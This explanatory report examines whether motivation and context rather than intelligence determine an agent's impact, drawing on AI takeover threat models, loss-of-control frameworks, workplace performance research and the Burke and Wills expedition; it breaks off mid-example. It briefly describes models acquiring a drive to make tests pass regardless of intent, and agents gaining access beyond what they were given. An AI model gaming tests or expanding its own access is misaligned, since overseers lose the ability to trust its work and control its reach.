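# Whether motivation and context, rather than intelligence, determine the impact of a capable agent

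## The claim and the terms it depends on

A common claim in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is that intelligence alone does little, and that an agent's impact depends on its goals and its situation. Some writers conclude that growing AI capability is not in itself dangerous. Others reply that people will give AI systems goals and access, or that a sufficiently capable system will acquire them for itself.

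An expert burglar can open almost any lock, silence most alarms and leave a house looking untouched. But if she has no wish to steal, has just arrived in an unfamiliar town, and her tools are in another country, she will take nothing tonight. Someone who counted only break-ins could not tell her from a person who has never picked a lock.

The burglar has *capability*, which is what an agent can do when it tries and has what it needs. (For people the usual word is ability.) *Intelligence*, meaning general skill at learning, reasoning and planning across many kinds of problem, is one source of capability. Practice is another, and it probably contributed more to her dexterity.

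First, she lacks *motivation*, which is whatever makes an agent choose one option over another and persist with it. Motivation includes both *goals*, which are the outcomes an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, and inhibitions, such as scruples or a fear of prison. Neither "motivation" nor "goal" implies feelings. A chess program has checkmate as its goal in this sense, whether or not it enjoys winning.

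She also lacks *context*, which consists of what an agent knows about its situation and the means it has to act in it. The burglar does not know which houses hold anything worth taking or who is away for the week, and even if someone told her, she would have no tools to break in.

*Impact* is how much difference an agent makes to the world, good or bad. *Power* is the ability to change one's environment, and it depends on resources and other people's cooperation as well as on intelligence. Power can go unused. A burglar with a full toolkit and a loyal gang still has power on an evening when she stays at home.

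### Three claims in one slogan

"Motivation and context matter, not intelligence" combines three theses that need different evidence. The *necessity claim* is that even a very capable agent has little impact without some motivation and some context. The *dominance claim* is that differences in motivation and context explain more of the differences in impact than differences in capability do. The *safety inference* is that, if either claim is true, rising capability alone is no cause for alarm.

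Someone can accept the necessity claim and reject the rest. Imagine a town of a thousand people who all want to steal equally, know the streets equally well and own the same tools, but differ widely in skill. The necessity claim is true there, since anyone who loses the tools or the desire to steal stops stealing. The dominance claim is false because motivation and context do not vary in this town, so skill accounts for every difference in how much people steal.

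In the next town, everyone has the same modest skill, and ten people out of a thousand want to steal. The dominance claim is true here as well, because motivation explains who steals and who does not. The safety inference still fails, because if everyone learns to open bank vaults, the ten thieves will take far more, even though nobody's motives have changed.

Only two conclusions about AI follow from the invented towns. The dominance claim is always about a particular population of agents, and the safety inference needs an extra premise. That premise is that the missing motivation or context will stay missing, or that whoever has it will use the new capability well or at least face safeguards that keep pace with it.

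### Two statements of the claim

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a short essay on Scientific American's blog network, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argue that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. They are responding to the film plot in which a machine becomes clever enough and then decides to take over. People find the plot credible, they argue, because they conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance. Primates can easily make this mistake because, in our evolutionary past, intelligence helped individuals gain social rank and reproduce. But intelligence is a means, as horns and claws are. Animals got their goals from natural selection, which wired survival into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms. AI systems never went through that process, so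 their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

Zador and LeCun support their claim with examples from other intelligent species. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the humans who seek power are rarely the smartest.

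In the terms above, Zador and LeCun assert the motivational half of the necessity claim and draw the safety inference from it. They say little about context. Their inference is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. They expect people to turn AI into weapons and worry about lost jobs and widening inequality, but they think people overestimate the threat of an accidental takeover by machines acting of their own accord. The same idea still circulates in popular writing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) includes the line "It's not intelligence we fear, but desire."

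A recent version of the claim, with a different emphasis, appears in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). The paper is a failure-mode analysis, meaning that it examines the routes by which AI could bring about disaster and the barriers that would have to fail. In the section "Why Intelligence Alone Is Not Enough", Sienicki and Sienicki argue that superhuman performance on cognitive tasks does not by itself establish existential danger, because an assessor still has to ask how that performance turns into influence.

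They compare intelligence with agency, resources, authority and coordination. The same model presents different risks when it answers single questions and when software runs it in a continuing process of planning, action and feedback. An external service can carry out an operation that the model could otherwise only describe. Permission to execute a decision, as opposed to recommending one, removes a point at which a person might have caught an error. And many systems built on one model can make the same mistake at the same time, with no plan behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki gather these into an expression for effective power:

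$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{effective}} = F(\mathbf{c}, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

Here $\mathbf{c}$ stands for the relevant cognitive capabilities, $a$ for autonomy, $r$ for access to resources, $d$ for delegated authority, $k$ for coordination and coupling between systems, and $\eta$ for the surrounding environment, institutions and controls. $F$ is deliberately left unspecified. Not every factor has to be present, and increasing one does not necessarily increase risk, since extra resources can go into monitoring. The formula can't be used for calculation, but it includes factors that a test score leaves out.

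Most of these factors belong to context, whereas Zador and LeCun wrote about motivation. Sienicki and Sienicki hold something close to the necessity claim but do not draw the safety inference. They agree that high intelligence alone does not establish a path to catastrophe, but add that it does not establish that safeguards will remain adequate either. A system of limited intelligence can have a large impact through wide deployment or a critical role, and a system with little autonomy can still assist a harmful user.

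### Threat models and catastrophes

A *threat model* is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route and under what conditions. A bank's threat model might be that a dismissed employee who still knows the alarm code comes in through the loading bay at the weekend. Unlike the word "burglars" on a list of worries, this shows the bank that changing the code would block the route. AI developers also write threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Meta's safety framework, which defines threat modelling as identifying how different actors could use the most advanced AI to produce specific catastrophic outcomes. Under that definition, every route starts with someone using the AI. In other threat models the AI system itself starts the chain, and Sienicki and Sienicki set out the links that such a chain would typically need: a hazardous process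 has real effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows and, for the worst outcomes, recovery fails too. Each link needs its own evidence, and much of the existing evidence is hard to place in any such chain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) criticises many evaluations for reporting performance numbers without linking them to the risk that people lose control of AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the key gaps in evidence on that risk.

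People use "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes, so this report follows *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which defines it as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A fraud that ruins one company does not qualify. *Existential* risks are the catastrophic risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential outcomes into human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which survivors can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. By these definitions, a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would not be existential if the survivors could rebuild and still shape their own future.

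### AI agents, their goals and their affordances

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An *AI agent* is a model that software runs in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as running a command or opening a web page. The software carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model proposes the next step. This continues until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit. The software is usually called a scaffold. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the scaffold as giving the model its tools and managing the interaction loop.

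An agent can get a goal in several ways. One is training, in which developers adjust the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A model rewarded for making programs pass their tests may acquire a lasting tendency to get tests to pass, whether or not that was exactly what the developers intended. Another is the written instructions that a product's developer applies to every session, for example to resolve customers' complaints and never to promise a refund. A third is a user's request, such as to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday. The request may last a minute and the effects of training last as long as the model does, but each can organise the agent's behaviour around an outcome, which is all that the word "goal" requires. Goals from different sources can also conflict.

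The agent's context likewise comes from several sources. What it knows about its situation comes from its training data, its instructions, the current request and whatever it can look up. Its *affordances* are the tools, access, permissions and resources through which it can affect the world. A person usually grants them, for example by connecting an email account, entering a password or setting a budget.

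*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, makes finer distinctions. It reserves "affordances" for the resources and opportunities in the environment, treats permissions (the authorisations to use them) separately, and adds the deployment context, meaning the intended use and the setting. An AI system that only scans and transliterates archival documents for an army shares a setting with one that works in the same army's targeting system, but their risks are very different. The report calls all of these factors extrinsic, as opposed to the intrinsic ones that belong to the AI system itself.

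Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of work involved in AI research and development, and that their capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The models available in late 2026 are stronger at coding than at work that calls for judgement. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

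### Capability and propensity

Those results concern capability. The intrinsic factor that goes with it is *propensity*, which is how likely a system is to behave in a certain way in given conditions. Stix and colleagues define capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, with good prompting and enough resources, and propensities as the behaviours it tends to display in real use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin on which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system that never does something may be unable to do it, lack the means, or not be trying, and, as with the burglar's clean record, we can't always tell which from its behaviour alone.

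Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, make the contrast mathematical. For capability they start from a standard model in the theory of testing, in which the probability of success on a task is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the system's level of the capability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, and $a$ sets how sharply success rises around that difficulty. The curve only ever goes up, so more capability never hurts. Propensities do not work like that, because a system can have too much of a trait as well as too little. So Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each task a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$, and multiply two such curves:

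$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and $A$ scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the band. The probability of success falls on either side, to roughly one half at each limit.

One example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, and both are wrong even if their arithmetic is perfect. On a scale of risk aversion, the band for this question runs from about −3 to 1, so a system can be quite bold and still choose well, while a moderate excess of caution is enough to spoil the choice. If the band has no upper limit, so that no amount of the trait is too much, the downward slope disappears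 and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

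## How ability, motivation and opportunity combine

The necessity claim is older than the debate about AI, and people in other fields have written it as a multiplication. In 1958, during the nuclear arms race, the political scientist J. David Singer proposed a formula for how threatening one state looks to another:

$$\text{perceived threat} = \text{estimated capability} \times \text{estimated intent}$$

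If a government is certain that its neighbour will never attack, it estimates intent at zero, and the neighbour's missiles add nothing to the perceived threat. But governments are rarely that certain, and even a small estimate of intent can produce a large perceived threat when capability is great. If we measure intent as the probability of an attack and multiply it by the number of missiles, a state with 1,000 missiles and a 1% chance of attacking scores 10, while a state with 10 missiles and a 50% chance scores 5. Robert Jervis uses two similar factors in *Deterrence and Perception*, the harm an opponent can inflict and the perceived probability that he will inflict it. He adds that deterrence can misfire when the two sides hold different beliefs about either factor.

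Work psychologists reached a similar formula while trying to explain why some employees do better than others. Norman Maier (1955) and Victor Vroom (1964) both held that performance depends on ability multiplied by motivation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) quotes Vroom's view that the two effects "are not additive but interactive", and reports that later researchers called the idea a "well-accepted truism".

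Blumberg and Pringle (1982), in *The Missing Opportunity in Organizational Research*, thought that theories of this kind predicted individual performance poorly because they left out the opportunity to perform. They proposed a model in which all three factors interact. Its usual simplified form is

$$P = A \times M \times O$$

where $P$ is performance, $A$ ability, $M$ motivation and $O$ opportunity. Chief Learning Officer's *The Physics of Talent* gives the example of someone who is good with customers and keen to serve them, but who works in the back stock room and never meets any. Opportunity in this sense is roughly what context is for an AI agent.

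### A product against a weighted sum

A product gives the necessity claim because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The rival formula is a weighted sum:

$$P = w_A A + w_M M + w_O O$$

Each $w$ is a fixed weight. An agent with no motivation loses only the middle term, and enough ability can make up for it.

The formulas also give different values for training. A small gain in ability, $\Delta A$, adds $MO\,\Delta A$ to the product, so it is worth more to someone with the motivation and opportunity to use it. The same gain adds $w_A\,\Delta A$ to the sum, whatever the person's motivation and opportunity. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

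Here are three invented burglars. Each factor has a score from 0 to 1, and the weights are 0.4 for ability and 0.3 each for motivation and opportunity. The expert now has her tools and knows the town, but she still doesn't want to steal.

| Burglar | Ability | Motivation | Opportunity | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Journeyman | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
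| Novice | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The expert has the highest weighted sum, even though she will never commit a burglary, and the lowest product. Suppose all three take a course that raises their ability by 0.1. Every weighted sum rises by 0.04, while the product rises by 0.08 for the novice, 0.04 for the journeyman and zero for the expert. But if debts raised the expert's motivation to only 0.25, her product would rise from zero to 0.20, the highest of the three.

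Ability, motivation and opportunity could all be necessary even if their scores don't multiply exactly, so evidence against multiplication is not automatically evidence against necessity. For example, a rule that took the lowest of the three scores would also give the expert zero.

### The test on employees

Van Iddekinge and colleagues tested the two-factor formula with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They searched more than 3,000 studies and found 57 that seemed suitable. Each had to include an objective test of cognitive ability, a measure of effort or the tendency to make an effort, and a measure of performance such as sales, exam scores or a supervisor's rating. None of the 57 reported enough statistics to test for an interaction, so the team wrote to the original researchers, and 33 of them sent raw data or ran the calculations themselves. This gave 40 samples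 (8,507 people) for the interaction and 55 samples (11,283 people) for the separate effects of ability and motivation.

For each sample, the researchers first predicted performance from a weighted sum of ability and motivation, then added the product of the two as an extra term. The added term barely improved the prediction. After corrections for imprecise measures and for samples with an unusually narrow range of scores, the correlation between predicted and actual performance rose from .56 to .58, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. A correlation of .58 means that the three terms together explained only about a third of the variance in performance (variance measures how widely scores spread around their average). Of that explained variance, ability accounted for 60.1%, motivation for 30.5% and their interaction, the product term, for 9.4%.

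The interaction didn't reliably take the predicted form either. If ability needs motivation, ability should matter more among highly motivated people. On average it did, but only slightly. The slope linking ability to performance was .22 for people one standard deviation below average motivation and .25 for people one standard deviation above. Across 67 separate analyses, the slope rose noticeably with motivation in 23, fell noticeably in 17 and hardly changed in 27. Van Iddekinge and colleagues had expected a larger interaction in laboratory studies, where experimenters can induce a wide range of motivation. They found the opposite. The interaction accounted for 17.0% of the explained variance on the job and 2.3% in the laboratory.

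Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues (2021) objected in *Interpreting Moderated Multiple Regression* that the additive conclusion may not be valid. They imagined the actors Dwayne Johnson, who is muscular, and Jim Parsons, who is much slighter, each next to a barbell. Neither man would lift it if both were absorbed in video games, and paralysis would stop them both however much they wanted to lift it. Adding ability to motivation gives the wrong answer in both cases.

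In their reply, *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues accept that multiplication would hold in these scenes but say that real organisations do not contain such people. Employers do not hire people with no physical ability for physically demanding jobs, and employees with no motivation tend to quit or get fired.

The more instructive part of the exchange is about a simulation. Vancouver and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which performance was exactly ability times motivation, with each factor averaging 0.5 and having a standard deviation of 0.1. A plain weighted sum still explained 98% of the variance. The reason is visible in the algebra. Write each person's ability as $0.5 + a$ and motivation as $0.5 + m$, where $a$ and $m$ are deviations from the average:

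$$(0.5 + a)(0.5 + m) = 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5m + am$$

A sum can capture every term except the last, $am$. If the factors are independent, the variance of $am$ is 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 variance of $0.5a + 0.5m$. Even if both factors were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a sum would explain about 86% of the variance in their exact product.

Vancouver and colleagues conclude that the standard method credits the sum of ability and motivation with effects that belong to their product. Van Iddekinge and colleagues answer that any product includes the separate effects of its factors, and that "interaction" properly means only what remains after those are removed. They also ran the significance test their critics preferred on 69 data sets. It detected an interaction in 7, and in only 5 of those did ability matter more as motivation rose.

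Van Iddekinge and colleagues seem right about the definition of an interaction. But a small interaction among employees tells us little about the necessity claim, which concerns agents at or near zero, because employers have already removed those people from the data. The exact product also fits poorly. In the simulated workforce, it would make ability matter 50% more for people one standard deviation above average motivation than for people one standard deviation below it, whereas the slopes of .22 and .25 differ by about 14%. Imprecise measures of motivation would shrink the difference somewhat, but a weighted sum is probably a decent description of ordinary work, except when motivation disappears.

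### Which factor explains more

The evidence counts against the dominance claim in several of these populations. When Van Iddekinge and colleagues left out the interaction and divided the explained variance between ability and motivation, ability accounted for 83% in training and about 71% in laboratory tasks. On the job, the split was even. Ability also accounted for about 78% when performance was measured by objective scores such as sales, but only half when it was measured by someone's judgement.

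Findings from schools resemble those from training. *The Relative Importance of Intelligence and Motivation as Predictors of School Achievement* (Kriegbaum, Becker and Spinath, 2018) pooled 74 studies of 80,145 people. Intelligence and motivation together explained 24% of the variance in achievement. Intelligence uniquely accounted for two thirds of that and motivation for a sixth, with the remainder shared between them. Neither meta-analysis included opportunity in the comparison, so we can't tell from them whether motivation and context together outweigh ability.

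Psychologists also disagree about how strongly ability predicts job performance. For decades, they relied on an estimate by Schmidt and Hunter (1998) that general ability tests correlate .51 with job performance. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) again argue, as they did in 2022, that the figure should be .31. That would reduce the share of variance in performance that test scores explain, which is the square of the correlation, from 26% to about 10%.

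The argument concerns *range restriction*. If a firm hires only high scorers, its employees' scores are similar and can't predict much, even if the test would have separated good applicants from bad ones. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards to estimate what it would be among all applicants. They generally based the size of the adjustment on studies that tested applicants and followed up those who were hired. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses tested people already in the job, whom the employer had almost never chosen by that test. Sackett and colleagues argue that restriction in such studies is usually small, so the large adjustment inflated the result. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), a meta-analysis of 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people, puts the correlation lower still, at .22 after corrections,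 or about 5% of the variance.

Several psychologists dispute the downward revision. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, points out that employers select for ability even when they give no test. Education reflects ability, interview performance correlates with it, and people drift towards jobs that suit their level, so ability varies less within an occupation than among applicants or in the general population. He also objects that the .51 estimate applied to jobs of medium complexity, whereas the .31 estimate mixes jobs of all kinds. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the decision not to correct for this narrower range of ability in studies of existing employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that the narrower range can matter in those studies, but only under unusual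 conditions, such as when an employer hired one applicant in ten or fewer on the basis of something very closely correlated with the test. They doubt that the average study met such conditions.

Another of the critics' arguments concerns what counts as performance. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* cites older data in which ability correlated .49 with hands-on tests of job tasks but only .27 with supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues reply that hands-on tests capture maximum performance. A soldier repairing a radio while an examiner watches will probably try hard for those few minutes, whereas typical performance over a year also depends on effort. This is the distinction between capability and propensity again, and it is a reason to expect ability tests to predict maximum performance better than typical performance. The dispute continues, with *In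 defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) arguing for continued use of the tests.

Even the lowest estimate for ability tests would lend little support to the dominance claim, because motivation does not necessarily explain the variance that intelligence leaves unexplained. In the same revision, the estimate for conscientiousness, a broad trait that includes diligence, fell from .31 to .21. Tests of job knowledge (.40) and samples of actual work (.33) did better than both intelligence tests and conscientiousness, and they also measure ability, though of a more specific kind than intelligence.

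### What a share of variance leaves out

As in the invented towns, all these percentages depend on how much each factor varies within the group. Van Iddekinge and colleagues suggest that motivation explained little in training because new recruits tend to be uniformly keen. Kulikowski's point about occupations applies the same reasoning to ability.

The effect is easy to calculate for a product. Let impact be $I = C \times M \times O$, with $C$ for capability. If the factors are independent and none of them is zero, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances add up:

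$$\operatorname{Var}(\log I) = \operatorname{Var}(\log C) + \operatorname{Var}(\log M) + \operatorname{Var}(\log O)$$

Suppose that in one population capability typically differs from the average by a factor of 1.26, and motivation and opportunity each by a factor of 2. Capability then explains about 5% of the variance in log impact. In a second population, where capability typically differs by a factor of 10 and everything else is the same, it explains about 85%. The same formula applies to both populations, and doubling any one agent's capability has the same effect in each.

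Employees in one occupation probably resemble the first population. Humans have similar bodies and brains, and employers and schools narrow the range of ability further. It is hard to say how narrow that range is in absolute terms, because intelligence tests rank people against each other and have no true zero. AI systems need not stay within such a range, and there is no obvious reason why one generation of models should be as close in ability to the next as two accountants are to each other.

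A million copies of one model all have the same capability, so any differences between their effects come from their instructions, tools and settings. The dominance claim is therefore true of those copies by construction but, as in the town with ten thieves, an upgrade would still increase their impact. Doubling the model's capability would double the impact of every copy with some motivation and opportunity.

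### When capability buys opportunity

If motivation and opportunity run from 0 to 1, an agent that wholeheartedly pursues an outcome and has every means it could use has an impact equal to its capability, $C$. Less motivation or opportunity reduces that impact. Raising motivation from 0.5 to 1 doubles the impact, but neither motivation nor opportunity can rise above 1, while capability has no ceiling and can double repeatedly.

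The strength of this argument depends on what opportunity includes. Permission fits the scale well because an agent can't have more than complete permission to do what it is able to do, but money and computing power have no such maximum. If opportunity includes resources that can grow without limit, capability loses its special status, and a mediocre agent with enormous resources could have more impact than a brilliant one with few.

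Capability and opportunity may not be independent, however, because able people often get into universities, impress interviewers and end up in jobs where their decisions affect more people. A study that compares surgeons in one hospital leaves out the role ability played in their becoming surgeons. AI agents can likewise look up information that nobody gave them, though how much context they acquire for themselves has to be measured.

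A simple way to model this is to let opportunity grow as a power of capability, starting from some initial level $O_0$:

$$O = O_0\,C^{k}, \qquad I = C \times M \times O = M\,O_0\,C^{1+k}$$

The exponent $k$ measures how readily capability turns into opportunity. If $k$ is 0, opportunity stays fixed and doubling capability doubles impact. If $k$ is 0.5, doubling capability multiplies impact by about 2.8, and if $k$ is 1, by 4. Nobody has measured $k$ for AI agents, and it surely isn't constant, since an agent might find public information easily but be unable to obtain a password. People can also lower $k$ by requiring approval before an agent gets new access.

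The ceiling on opportunity limits this process but does not prevent it. Suppose $k$ is 1, $O_0$ is 0.01 and capability starts at 1. Opportunity reaches its maximum of 1 when capability reaches 100, and by then impact has grown ten-thousandfold. After that, impact grows only in proportion to capability.

If either motivation $M$ or initial opportunity $O_0$ is zero, impact stays at zero for any capability $C$ and any $k$. This is the best case for the safety inference, but it requires a value of exactly zero. With $k$ at 1 and opportunity still below its ceiling, a 32-fold increase in capability makes up for a thousandfold reduction in motivation.

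A weak motivation is also hard to tell from none while capability is low. With the same numbers, an agent with a motivation of 0.001 and a capability of 1 has an impact of 0.00001, which any observer would take for zero. At a capability of 100, its impact is 0.1, ten times that of a fully motivated agent with a capability of 1.

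## What a skilled agent cannot do without knowledge of its situation

An agent with every tool it needs can still fail because it doesn't know something about the place where it is working. Suppose the expert burglar now wants to steal and is standing at a keypad with her tools. She lacks *situational knowledge*, the particular facts of a place, a time and the people involved, such as the code for this door or the hour when the guard takes his break.

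General skill does not include facts like the code to a particular door, because they could easily have been different. If the owner picked a four-digit code at random, a burglar's first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, regardless of the burglar's intelligence. If two houses look identical from the street but have different codes, no single guess will open both doors, however well reasoned.

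Skill starts to matter once there is some evidence. Suppose four of the keys are worn. A careful observer infers that the code uses each of those digits once, which leaves 24 possible orders. The code holds $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits of information, of which the worn keys supply about 8.7, leaving 4.6. The expert gains those 8.7 bits by looking at the keys, which a careless burglar never does, but she still has 24 codes to choose from until she finds another clue.

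Some knowledge is hard to pass on. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called it *tacit knowledge* and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall stays upright by steering toward that side. For a given angle of lean, the curvature of the bicycle's path should be inversely proportional to the square of its speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it does not enable a beginner to ride.

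Tacit knowledge can be general, like knowing how to cycle, or local. A programmer who has looked after the same software for years may sense which part will break after a change, without being able to say why. A newcomer can't find that in the manual. But people and machines can still learn tacit knowledge. Polanyi also cited recognising a face, which software has now learned to do from examples, without anyone writing down the rules.

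### Burke and Wills at Cooper's Creek

In 1860, Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition to cross Australia from south to north, through country that Europeans barely knew. On the way back, they and their companion John King ran out of food. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* describes how they became stranded at Cooper's Creek because they could not carry enough water to cross the desert to the nearest colonial outpost. The Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, seemed to be thriving. They gave the explorers cakes made from the crushed seed pods of nardoo, a clover-like fern.

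In his lecture *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), which shares its title with his book, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses the story to examine how people live in an immense range of habitats with few genetic adaptations to any particular one. If people were clever enough to work out how to live anywhere, stranded explorers should manage reasonably well. Burke, Wills and King had strong reasons to try, but they couldn't feed themselves by fishing or hunting. They survived for a time on fish from the Yandruwandha people and on nardoo.

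The nardoo was making them ill. It contains an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1), and a lack of thiamine causes beriberi, which severely weakens people. According to the National Museum of Australia, the Yandruwandha eliminated the enzyme when they prepared the plant, whereas Burke and Wills ate it raw. According to Henrich's book, however, the explorers copied part of the preparation but missed the steps that mattered. The Yandruwandha ground the nardoo with plenty of water, which washed out some of the enzyme. They baked the cakes in contact with ash, which may have destroyed more of it, and they used only mussel shells to eat nardoo gruel, which may also have limited the damage.

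It is hard to see how the explorers could have worked this out by reasoning. Nardoo filled their stomachs, the harm took weeks to appear, and men in their position had other reasons to feel weak. Nobody in 1861 knew that vitamins existed. The Yandruwandha presumably didn't know about thiamine either, but their routine worked even if nobody could explain it. *Lost explorers*, a teaching page from OpenEvo, describes this kind of knowledge as accumulated over thousands of years by the people of a region.

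The explorers could have asked for more help, but Burke made that harder. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, a Yandruwandha man gave Burke some fish and then took his oilcloth, and Burke ran after him and fired over his head. Burke and Wills died, but King went to live with the Yandruwandha, and a relief party found him alive in September 1861.

King's survival is the closest the story comes to a controlled comparison. He was stranded at the same creek as Burke and Wills with the same equipment, and there is no sign that he was cleverer than either of them. The comparison is imperfect because the Yandruwandha gave him food as well as access to their knowledge. Poor leadership and bad planning also helped to strand the party. Other European explorers had recognised how much local people knew, and *The Aboriginal Story of Burke and Wills* (2024) describes how these explorers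 recruited Aboriginal companions as guides, trackers and finders of food and water.

Henrich concludes, in a CIFAR article on his work, that "Our intelligence alone isn't the whole story". The case supports the necessity claim well, but it supports the dominance claim only for a group like the one at the creek, whose members probably differed far more in local knowledge than in intelligence. General knowledge from elsewhere might also have helped, since a modern doctor no cleverer than Wills might have recognised beriberi and suspected the food. Language models carry a great deal of such knowledge, and a museum now describes the danger of nardoo on its website.

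### Newcomers and insiders

Software work offers a way to measure local knowledge. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task takes skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and knew the field but had no background in the particular task.

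In a side experiment, Kwa and colleagues tested AI agents on a small set of real changes to METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the issues as the people who maintained the code. The agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict, so they performed like skilled newcomers to the code.

The size of that gap is easier to judge in terms of the formula that Kwa and colleagues fitted to their results:

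$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the agent's time horizon, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If the contractors' ratio held for tasks of that length, a maintainer would finish the same work in 6 to 22 minutes, so o3's horizon would be 5 to 18 times shorter when measured in maintainers' time, a gap of 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so local knowledge made as much difference as roughly 16 to 29 months of AI progress. They also noted that the trend may have sped up since 2024. If horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead, the same gap would equal 8 to 15 months of progress.

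This conversion is rough because the sample was small and maintainers have practice with their code as well as facts about it. The ratio may also depend on the length of the task. Suppose a newcomer needs two hours to learn how a program fits together and then works as fast as an insider. A 15-minute fix takes the newcomer nine times as long, but a 20-hour project takes only 10% longer. If the missing knowledge is tacit, or if new gaps keep turning up, the newcomer's disadvantage will shrink much less as the task gets longer.

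Kwa and colleagues also noticed that agents struggled when they had to seek out relevant information or got no clear feedback. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks.

Varying what a model knows about a task is a more direct test, because its general ability stays the same. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, did this with tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. More context about the task improved the models' results, but so did more reasoning effort and more scaffolding. Missing context was therefore only one of the things limiting their results.

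On some tasks, an agent can pick up part of the missing context as it works. When software can check the answer, the agent can learn from each failed test something about what the task requires, and try again. When a task is hard to score, the standard may be known only to the people who will use the result. This may be one reason the agents that Kwa and colleagues tested struggled without clear feedback, though poor judgement would have had the same effect.

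### How much can a few frames of video reveal?

Some writers think that a sufficiently intelligent agent would need little information. In *That Alien Message* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to change brightness in a pattern, which is a message from another universe. Its recipients study each fragment for a long time and work out far more about the senders than the senders expect. Yudkowsky argues that human scientists learn only a small part of what they could from their data. He suggests that a superintelligence watching through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still think Newton's theory more likely.

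The pseudonymous writer titotal replied that the frames leave too many theories open. A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose that the frames are a tenth of a second apart, and measure the distance fallen in units of 4.9 centimetres. The first three frames, numbered $n = 0, 1, 2$, give distances of 0, 1 and 4. Both of these laws fit perfectly:

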